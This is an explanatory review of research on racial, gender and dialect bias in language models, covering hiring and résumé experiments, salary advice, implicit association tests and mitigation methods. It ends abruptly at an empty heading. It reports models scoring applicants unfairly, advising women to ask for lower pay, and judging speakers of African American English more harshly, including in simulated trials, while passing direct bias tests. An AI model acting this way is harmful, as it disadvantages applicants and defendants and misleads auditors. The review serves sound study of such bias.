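Chat models, which are post-trained to answer questions and follow instructions, have more often favoured women. An and colleagues (2025) created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with random combinations of experience, education and skills. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score them for entry-level jobs. The models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications, the researchers report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. At a given score cutoff, this bias changed an applicant's chance of getting the job by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

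Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a similar experiment by Prasanna Tambe and others with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The researchers changed only names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. Women and people of colour got slightly higher ratings than white men, often by just a few percentage points. The pattern remained when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the transcripts, or described the district as mostly white instead of diverse. They also computed impact ratios, but these were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

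Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, used language models to write 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions for 70 professions. Each of 22 models then received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and picked the better candidate. Rozado swapped the names and asked again, so that each CV competed once as a man's and once as a woman's.

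In 30,690 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women by more than chance would explain. They picked women more often in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for which gender, the gap disappeared, so the names must have caused it.

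The gap also nearly disappeared when the models rated each CV by itself from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. (Rozado reports that this difference was overwhelmingly significant for all models together but not for any single one. Those results are hard to reconcile, because 22 equal samples that combine to a t-value of 16 should average about 3.4 each, which is well above the usual threshold.)

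A ten-point scale allows ties. If a model gives both CVs an 8, the scores hide any slight preference for the woman, but that preference would decide a forced choice. Rozado's CVs were also very evenly matched. The name would probably matter less if one candidate were clearly stronger, so 56.9% is not an estimate of the share of jobs women would win.

### The candidate listed first

The order of the candidates had a larger effect than their gender in Rozado's experiment. The models picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had a significant preference for the first. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, picked the second more often.

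The woman came first in half the prompts and second in the other half, so these two percentages are enough to work out her chances in each position. Let a be her share of wins when listed first and b her share when listed second:

(a + b) / 2 = 0.569

(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.635

The second equation uses the fact that the man came first whenever the woman came second. The solution is a = 0.704 and b = 0.434, so a woman won about 70% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second. A researcher who always listed the man first would have concluded that these models prefer men.

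Swapping the positions keeps the order from skewing the experiment's average, but a real applicant appears in only one position. If a company's software lists candidates alphabetically or by the date they applied, a model like these will favour some of them because of their position alone. Other irrelevant details had smaller effects. Adding "he/him" or "she/her" after a name raised that candidate's share of selections to 53.0%, and the candidate labelled "Candidate A" was chosen over "Candidate B" 52.3% of the time.

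### Résumés that models write and then score

Both applicants and employers now use language models, so bias can enter before an employer sees the application. *Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan that PNAS published on November 16, 2026, tested both uses for bias. Elass (2024) had registered the design two and a half years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The team would tell a model that a job seeker was a woman or a man, or leave gender out.

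The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés, 60 from each model for each of 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) lists the six models as Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Most are newer than the models in the earlier experiments.

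The résumés for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The team then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess which gender the model had written each résumé for. It was right 81% of the time. Hiding the name from a recruiter would therefore leave strong clues to gender in the text, which the applicant may not have noticed. Giving the model detailed facts about a person's education and experience reduced the differences in wording, probably because it had less to invent.

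Next, the models scored the candidates. In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. When the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, its score could change. The wording that a model had chosen for a man or a woman could also change the score on its own. A woman who used a model to write her application could therefore score slightly lower because of both its wording and her stated gender.

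A cutoff can make a gap of 2.7% matter, and the same bias can look acceptable or suspicious depending on how many applicants pass. In a simulated first screening for jobs with under 10% women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through. If scores follow a bell curve and half of all applicants pass, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations produces that gap, with 52.4% of men and 47.6% of women passing and an impact ratio of 0.91. If only about the top 5% pass, the same shift lets through 5.6% of men and 4.4% of women. The gap falls to 1.2 points, but the impact ratio drops to 0.78, below the four-fifths guideline.

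The models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap, the difference reached about $186. When a name was the only signal of gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 suggested more. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT found a similar effect in 86,000 AI responses, with salary advice for the same candidate changing by gender. A woman who follows such advice may ask for less without knowing that a man would have been advised to ask for more.

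Asking the models to be neutral barely helped. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, as Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions. Tamkin and colleagues did remove most of the bias with instructions, but their best instructions were much more specific than a request to be neutral. Also, telling a model to ignore a stated gender can't remove gendered wording from the résumé. Employers should not assume that a sentence about fairness in the prompt works.

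### Opposite gaps that average to zero

Averaged across all 98 occupations, the scoring gap in the Bocconi experiment was close to zero. Carrasco Farré concludes that a model can look fair on average and still be unfair in individual occupations, so an audit should check each one.

Suppose two occupations each have 1,000 applicants, and women make up 10% of applicants in the first and 90% in the second. A model marks women down by 2.7% in the first and up by 2.7% in the second. An auditor who averages over the two occupations finds no gap, but one who averages over the 1,000 women finds that they gain 2.2%, because 900 of them applied where the model favours women. The average man gains just as much, for the same reason. The bias hurts the 100 women and 100 men who applied for work unusual for their gender, so it helps to preserve the gender imbalance in each occupation.

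Rozado found a related pattern, in which the models chose the woman more often in professions with a larger female share (a correlation of 0.48). But they chose her more than half the time almost everywhere. Women could be doing better where they are already common in both experiments, with only Rozado's models also preferring women in general. Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted each other because of opposite biases cancelling out. That may explain some of the results near zero, but it can't explain why the models favored women in all of Rozado's professions.

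### Why the results point in different directions

Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi had mid-sized open-source chat models choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. In more than 40 million simulations, most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs, eWeek reports.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 29 models and 177 American occupations. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women was about as large as the advantage from another year of education. In past experiments with human employers, by the paper's estimates, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive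 responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, while women received 4% more.

| Experiment | What the model did | How it learned the group | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Answered yes or no | Stated, or a name | Women and people who were not white gained; people over 60 lost |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked résumés by similarity to a job | Name | White people and men gained; Black men lost most |
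| An and colleagues | Scored one résumé | Randomly assigned identity | Women gained; Black men lost |
| Tambe and others | Rated one application | Name and pronouns | Women and people of colour gained slightly |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Chose between a man and a woman | Gender of the two applicants | Men gained, most in well-paid jobs |
| Rozado | Chose between a man and a woman | Name | Women gained |
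| Bocconi team | Scored one résumé | Stated, or a name | Depended on the occupation |
| Wang and colleagues | Made hiring decisions | Stated | Women and Black people gained; disabled people lost |

The type of model probably explains the sharpest conflict. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models measured how similar two texts were rather than answering a question about a person, so whatever chat models learn in post-training about treating people fairly had little chance to affect the ranking.

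Model size is a less convincing explanation for the Indian results, because Rozado's 22 models included small open ones, such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and these also favoured women. The advertisements, the country or the wording of the prompts may have made the difference. Pay doesn't clearly explain the difference either, because Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women grew with wages, while in the Indian experiment the preference for men was strongest in well-paid jobs.

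The way a test signals race or gender affects the size of the gap and sometimes its direction. Stating gender had a larger effect than using names in Rozado's experiment, and the same was true of race in Claude 2.0. GPT 5.4 reversed the usual pattern in pay advice when it had only a name. Names can also suggest age or social class as well as race, so two lists of "Black names" may not test quite the same thing.

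The age of the models also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. The Bocconi team used newer models than Rozado or An and colleagues and found no overall advantage for women, but it also used different occupations and a different task. The disagreement about Black men remains unexplained. An and colleagues and the Wharton experiment both had chat models assess one applicant at a time, and both included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang and colleagues found no sign that race and gender interact, which makes a penalty specific to Black men even harder to explain.

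### Overcorrection or an artefact of the test

When a model favours women and minorities, the cause might be overcorrection, in which post-training meant to stop the model from demeaning certain groups teaches it to prefer them. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that Claude 2.0 had generalised too far from training prompts meant to counter racism and sexism. They also suggested that the people who rated its answers may have had different preferences from the median American voter. Knowledge at Wharton also gives overcorrection as a possible reason for its results.

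The tests might also create the preference for women. Two almost identical CVs, one from a man and one from a woman, give a model little besides gender to base a choice on, and the situation resembles a test of bias. A model might pick the woman there and still ignore gender in one long application among hundreds. Rozado's results are consistent with this, since the gap nearly vanished when models rated CVs one at a time, and even pronouns and arbitrary labels could affect a choice. But An and colleagues and the Wharton researchers found an advantage for women without putting two candidates side by side, so forced choices can't be the whole explanation.

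Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of training, comparing ten models before and after post-training. Their figures imply that women's advantage rose from about 3% to 13% and Black candidates' from 2% to 10%, while the penalty for disability rose from 3% to 8%. Most of the preference therefore arises during post-training.

That doesn't prove that attempts at fairness caused the amplification. Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything in the files. Afterwards, the weight they gave to each qualification was 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, and the weight they gave to being female or Black was about five times as large, so the influence of race and gender grew only somewhat faster than that of qualifications. The weight on disability was 2.5 times as large, which means it shrank relative to qualifications. Much of what Wang and colleagues call amplification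 may come from the models learning to do the task at all.

They also examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples in favour of equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender equality and 40% rarer than those for racial equality. This fits the idea that models favour the groups defended in their training data. However, examples in favour of racial equality were also more common than those for gender equality, yet women gained more than Black candidates across all the models. One dataset and three groups are not enough evidence to establish the cause.

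A better test would examine each model before and after post-training, using both a bare comparison of two CVs and a realistic application with a subtle signal of gender. If overcorrection causes the preference for women, it should appear after post-training in both formats. If the test itself creates the preference, it should fade in the realistic application. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that realistic details about the employer brought out a preference for women and Black candidates, which is evidence against the second explanation. To test whether fairness training is responsible, researchers could post-train one copy of Olmo 3 with the examples about discrimination and another without them. If the second copy learned to judge qualifications equally well but showed no preference for women, that would be strong evidence of overcorrection.

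### From invented applicants to real ones

Invented applicants are more alike than real ones. Rozado notes that choosing between them resembles the last stage of hiring, when an employer compares a few similar finalists. It is less like the first stage, when large differences in experience might outweigh a small preference. Wang and colleagues found that when work experience was missing from a profile, post-trained models penalised women, Black people and disabled people more than others. An experiment that uses only complete CVs would not detect this.

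Most of these CVs also came from language models. Rozado acknowledges that real men and women may describe the same work differently. A test that swaps only the name keeps the wording the same, so it misses any effect of wording that acts as a proxy for gender. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that two commercial recruitment platforms gave generic AI-written CVs higher scores than CVs written by people, even though the AI-written ones lacked obvious information. A gap measured with AI-written CVs may not be the same size among applicants who write their own.

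The platforms also scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, so a rejected applicant who submitted one CV under two names would learn little from the result.

These experiments also can't show what an employer does with a score. A recruiter might interview everyone above a low cutoff, read only the top ten files or ignore the ranking, and the same bias would have different effects in each case. Because the applicants are invented, the experiments can't show who applies, who gives up after a low salary recommendation or who would have done the job well. Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may do better at the next. If many firms use models with the same bias, the applicant could face it repeatedly, though how often depends on which models the firms use and how closely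 they follow them.

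## Indirect tests of models that pass direct bias tests

A question about whether women are bad managers names both a group and a stereotype. The people who rate a model's answers during post-training recognise the stereotype at once and reward the model for rejecting it. Direct tests use the same kind of question, so a good score may show only that post-training worked on such questions.

Open racism is well known, so developers filter it out of training text and penalise it in feedback. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers took no such steps against subtler prejudice. Kalluri adds in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers seem to have ignored the problem or not known about it. Feedback may reinforce this prejudice, since *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports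 biases against African American Language in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training.

### GPT-4's word pairs

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 the usual direct tests, and it did very well. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Its continuations of open-ended prompts about different groups were similar in sentiment and emotion. It also treated groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

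The team then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words. People tend to be faster when the sorting rule matches a stereotype. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues had it pair the words in writing. In one prompt, they gave GPT-4 a shuffled list of 16 words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each.

| GPT-4's choice | Words |
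|---|---|
| Black | horrible, humiliate, tragic, agony, painful, terrible, awful, nasty |
| White | marvelous, superb, glorious, lovely, wonderful, pleasure, beautiful, joyful |

The score is the share of negative words paired with "black", plus the share of positive words paired with "white", minus 1. Here that gives 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the highest possible score. A score of 0 means no pattern, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype. (The paper's worked example uses this calculation, but its printed formula divides by how often the model chose each label, which can give a different result.)

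Most results were less extreme. When GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy", it gave five of the seven humanities to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 0.43. The paper describes GPT-4 as 250% more likely to link science with boys than with girls, but the correct figure is 150%, since it gave five sciences to "boy" and two to "girl".

Between March and May 2024, Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 such prompts on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health or age. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of them, all except those about Asian and Hispanic names. The bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. Race produced the strongest associations, and larger models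 generally scored higher than smaller ones.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the same method to the words "transgender" and "cisgender". The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired "transgender" with the negative words.

### Choosing between two people

An association matters more if it changes a decision, so Bai and colleagues wrote a relative decision test to match each word test. In one prompt, GPT-4 made up profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. When matching a Black and a white candidate to an executive and a secretarial job, it more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. An unbiased model would make the stereotyped assignment half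 the time. The eight models differed from that rate on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, all except those about Buddhism and body weight, although the effects were weaker than in the word tests.

The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists, evidently because post-training had taught them to treat some of the decisions, but not the lists, as sensitive. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own decisions for bias, it mostly failed to find any.

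Bai and colleagues chose decisions in which neither answer is plainly wrong. This makes the test subtle but some results hard to judge. Leading a workshop on weddings isn't obviously worse than leading one on management, whereas an executive job clearly pays better than a secretarial one.

In a further check, the researchers had GPT-4 write a single profile and answer yes or no to one assignment, instead of choosing between two people. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science and 100% of the time that they should study humanities, which is much less stereotyped than its choices between two people. Bai and colleagues conclude that relative decisions reveal more bias. But the yes-or-no answers were still biased. GPT-4 agreed to unfavourable assignments 85% of the time for members of marginalised groups and only 59% of the time for other people.

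### The same sentence in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), the *Nature* version of Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study, goes further by testing models without mentioning the group. It compares African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, with standard American English. Linguists have long played listeners recordings of speakers of two dialects and asked what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the recordings with text, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers also used tweets in the two dialects that did not match in meaning, because people who speak different dialects often write about different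 things too.

The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective in a set. The adjectives came from studies that had recorded Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933. The five strongest associations show how much GPT-4's answers about African Americans differed from its associations with the dialect.

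| Source | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans on African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans on African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4 on African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4 on speakers of African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

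Hofmann and colleagues call the attitudes in the models' direct answers "overt" and those in their reactions to dialect "covert". The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in people, including those from 1933, based on crowd-sourced ratings of how favourable each adjective is.

African American English also affected the models' decisions. They were less likely to link its speakers with jobs in general, and least likely to link them with psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they linked most strongly with the dialect included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in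 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

These rates can't predict how a tool used in court would behave, because they pool models of very different ability, including GPT-2, and no sensible tool would convict most defendants based on a tweet. The differences between the rates still show that the models treated the dialect as evidence about a person, although it was irrelevant.

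Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against departures from standard English could not explain the results. They tested this with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with texts containing errors. Each of eight features of African American English, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", also triggered the stereotypes by itself.

### Larger models and human feedback

The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 (2019) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. A developer who tested the models only with direct questions would have concluded that the larger ones were less prejudiced.

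To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average rating of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| About African Americans, asked directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| About speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

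The gap between overt and covert attitudes grew from about 0.9 to 2.1, entirely because answers to direct questions improved. The covert ratings also rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Human feedback therefore made the prejudice harder to notice without making it clearly worse. The comparison involves only two models, which may also differ in other ways.

### What newer models do

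*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed only a name in the text, and the other presented the same content in African American English and in standard English.

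All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by about 31 points. An audit that changed only names would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed the much larger penalty for writing in African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily spot, which fits the signs of overcorrection in experiments with invented applicants.

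The dialect also cut the share of texts that the models called professional in tone by 77 percentage points. Törnberg rightly argues that nothing in the language itself justifies this, but "professional" describes a social convention, and a model may correctly predict how many employers would react to "ain't" in a cover letter. An employer who used that prediction to choose staff would pass on the systemic bias it accurately reflects. Convention is a much weaker excuse for 16 of the 19 models rating the same content as less intelligent in African American English. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg wrote using a list of dialect features, so the gaps may be smaller for people who use only a few of those features.

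*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test on newer models, with and without a chain of thought. The test covered 15 stereotypes on which the older models had shown consistent bias.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
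| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the associations were still strong in all four. Reasoning removed most of the effect in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and almost none in the other two. The OpenAI comparison is the least certain, because o3 and GPT-4.1 are separate models that may differ in more than reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models than any of those in the two 2026 studies.

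### One tweet at a time or two side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the models one text at a time, but employers often compare candidates. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated each tweet separately in one condition and both versions together in the other.

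The models rated standard English more favourably in both conditions, and the gap was larger when they were given the two versions together. Kondapally and colleagues measured this gap with Cohen's d, here the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52% on average, and the number of traits with a d above 0.5 went from eight to eleven. A high d can reflect a small but consistent gap. If standard English scored one point higher in half the pairs and tied in the rest, d would be 1, which counts as a large effect.

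Part of the increase may come from the coarse scale, which can hide a slight preference when a model rates each tweet alone. The same may have happened with the CVs in Rozado's hiring experiment. Other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in the side-by-side condition, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets separately. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that overt attitudes were more positive. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, while the labelled tweets still contained all the features that trigger the prejudice.

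Finally, the team fine-tuned Llama to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the gap on half of the traits. In side-by-side ratings, it reduced the gap on four traits and increased it on eight. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the successes, but according to its results section, the gaps on both grew. Its conclusion that the method significantly reduces overall bias is therefore overstated. Other researchers have since used dialect tests to check other kinds of training.

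### Knowing a stereotype and using it

The word association test forces a model to pair a word like "painful" with either black or white. Neither choice has a sensible basis, so the model may choose the best-known association, which is the stereotype. A person who rejects the stereotype could do the same in a word game. The score might therefore measure only whether the model has learned the stereotype.

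Bai and colleagues partly accept this. They do not want a model without any such associations, because it could not recognise a stereotype in someone else's text. They recommend using the test to find areas to study more closely, and they warn against comparing its scores with those from people. Psychologists also disagree about the human test, with some thinking it measures a person's hidden attitudes and others thinking it mostly measures which things the person has often encountered together.

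The reasoning experiment suggests that the score measures more than which stereotypes a model has learned. Claude Opus 4.1 has presumably learned the same stereotypes whether or not it reasons first, yet its score fell by more than two-thirds when it did. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear with negative or positive words, as in "cause damage" and "restore peace". The models reproduced these pairings too, and reasoning did not reduce the pattern. So reasoning did not weaken associations in general, but it seems to have stopped some models from applying those that post-training had marked as unacceptable. Apsel and Jones caution that these models may still be biased in ways the test does not detect.

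Hofmann and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because it names no group and doesn't force the model to divide words between two groups. Asking what a speaker "tends to be" could still lead the model to describe other people's prejudices. The job and trial results are better evidence that models use such prejudices, because those tasks required the models to make their own judgements.

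### The other meanings of "black"

"Black" is also a colour, and English has long connected darkness with bad things, so GPT-4's perfect score might have little to do with race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao, Hofmann and Bai, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using association prompts about negative words, guilt and weapons. A model choosing at random would link "black" with the bad word 50% of the time.

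| Prompt | Links "black" or a Black name with the bad word |
|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", before post-training | 64.1% |
| "Black" and "white", after post-training | 91.4% |
| The same, with wording that indicates colour | 93.6% |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake, after post-training | 38.5% |

The post-trained model behaved almost as if every prompt were about colour. When names made clear that a prompt was about people, the bias disappeared and even reversed slightly. This is a serious problem for the original study's most striking result. Bai and colleagues had themselves found weaker associations for African names than for the word "black".

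Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it to be about race, whatever the speaker meant. They also think the ambiguity explains why the bias persists, because a model that does not register race would not apply what it learned about racism. Tests of the model's internal activity support this account, as does fine-tuning that taught a smaller Llama to read the words as racial, which cut the biased answers from 97.3% to 42.4%. But the fine-tuning result would be just as likely if the original answers had never been about people.

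The objection does not apply to the whole field. The gender tests used names such as Julia and Ben, which are not colour words, and still found bias. The dialect experiments do not use the word "black".

### Predicting real decisions

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, note that measures of association do not always agree with measures of biased behaviour, so some researchers doubt that associations are worth measuring. They point out that those comparisons used associations calculated from a model's internal numbers, and argue that associations in its written answers are a better guide.

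Bai and colleagues support this with evidence from GPT-4. A one-point rise in the word association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its list of word pairs was already in the text when it assigned the workshops, and it may have made its decision match the list. The decisions also used the same themes as the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how well the result applies to realistic tasks. The study's 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, had already described the evidence on prediction as mixed.

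Hiring experiments give more reason to doubt that word tests predict a model's decisions. In the word tests, models associate women with home and powerlessness, yet most chat models favour women when choosing between equal candidates for a job. These results are compatible, because a model may prefer a woman for a given vacancy and still steer her towards secretarial work when two jobs are open. But nobody could have predicted the preference for women from the association scores.

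Törnberg found a similar mismatch within a single set of models. The models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points, but more hireable. When the signal was written dialect instead of a name, both ratings fell. The stereotype about character therefore carried over to the hiring judgement only with dialect. An auditor would have to test a hiring tool's decisions with both signals to find out how it treats Black applicants.

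## Experiments that measure bias before and after mitigation

A company that claims to have removed bias from a model could mean that different groups now get similar results, that changing the group recorded in a person's file no longer changes the decision, or that the model holds no information about groups. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Similar results are the hardest to define because the usual ways of measuring them conflict.

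### Equal error rates and unequal results

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50% would repay a loan, and in group B, 20% would. The lender adjusts its model until it has the same error rates in both groups, approving 80% of the people who would repay (the true-positive rate) and 10% of those who would default (the false-positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
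|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved, of these | 400 | 160 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| Approved, of these | 50 | 80 |
| Approved in total | 450 | 240 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 89% | 67% |

The odds that an approved applicant repays equal the group's original odds multiplied by the true-positive rate and divided by the false-positive rate. Here that means multiplying by 8. Group A goes from 1 to 1 up to 8 to 1, and group B goes from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 1. Since the multiplier is the same, the groups can end up equal only if they started equal. (A model that never approved a defaulter would be an exception.)

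The lender would have to cut group B's false-positive rate to 2.5% to make approvals equally reliable in both groups while still approving 80% of good borrowers in each. Among people who would default, those in group A would then be four times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova and a team led by Jon Kleinberg separately published proofs of such conflicts in 2016. A claim that a model is now fair therefore means little without the name of the fairness measure used.

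Matched-pair tests avoid this conflict because both versions of a file have the same finances and so the same chance of repayment. Most of the experiments below use these tests, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out when the results are averaged.

### Removing gender from word vectors

An early method for reducing bias altered word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language programs used to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction that represented gender. They then subtracted each gender-neutral word's component along that direction, which left "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he". Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards.

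In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested whether gender bias remained in word vectors after correction. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before the correction and the 500 that leaned most strongly female, then used a program to sort the corrected vectors into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original gender lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. For example, the correction moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

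Some of that clustering is harmless, since nurses and caregivers do related work. But a program trained on the corrected vectors could still learn to treat the two clusters differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the link they measured, but the words' links to one another preserved much of the same information.

### Preference training and dialect

Post-training often uses pairs of answers in which raters have marked the better one. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, developers adjust the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied this and two other methods to Llama 3 8B in *Aligning to What?*, using Anthropic's preference data on helpful and harmless answers. They then repeated the dialect test of Hofmann and colleagues, who had found that human feedback improved a model's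 direct answers about African Americans but not its reaction to their dialect.

For each trait, the team compared its probability after a tweet in African American English with its probability after the standard English version, and averaged the logarithm of the ratio. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, although answers to direct questions about race shifted more easily.

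Direct preference optimisation moved the scores by 0.175 on average, enough to make a trait about 19% more likely after African American English relative to standard English. The same training moved the scores by only 0.053 when the team had first fine-tuned the model on 100,000 sample instructions and answers. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that this preliminary step, which is standard practice, makes biases more rigid. However, the figures don't show whether bias fell, because a shift that affects all traits alike leaves the stereotype intact.

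The pattern persisted with longer training, two other sets of preferences, and 74,806 examples translated into African American English. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which also changed little. Meta's own post-trained version, Llama 3 Instruct, was a partial success. It came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked almost every trait more strongly with standard English. The team counts this as a new bias, though it seems less harmful than a stereotype because it applies to both good and bad traits.

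These experiments show that general harmlessness training leaves dialect bias largely in place, but they leave open whether training aimed at dialect would work. The translated examples changed the language of the conversations without rewarding the model for treating speakers equally, and the team had the resources to train only a small set of added parameters.

### Asking the model to be fair

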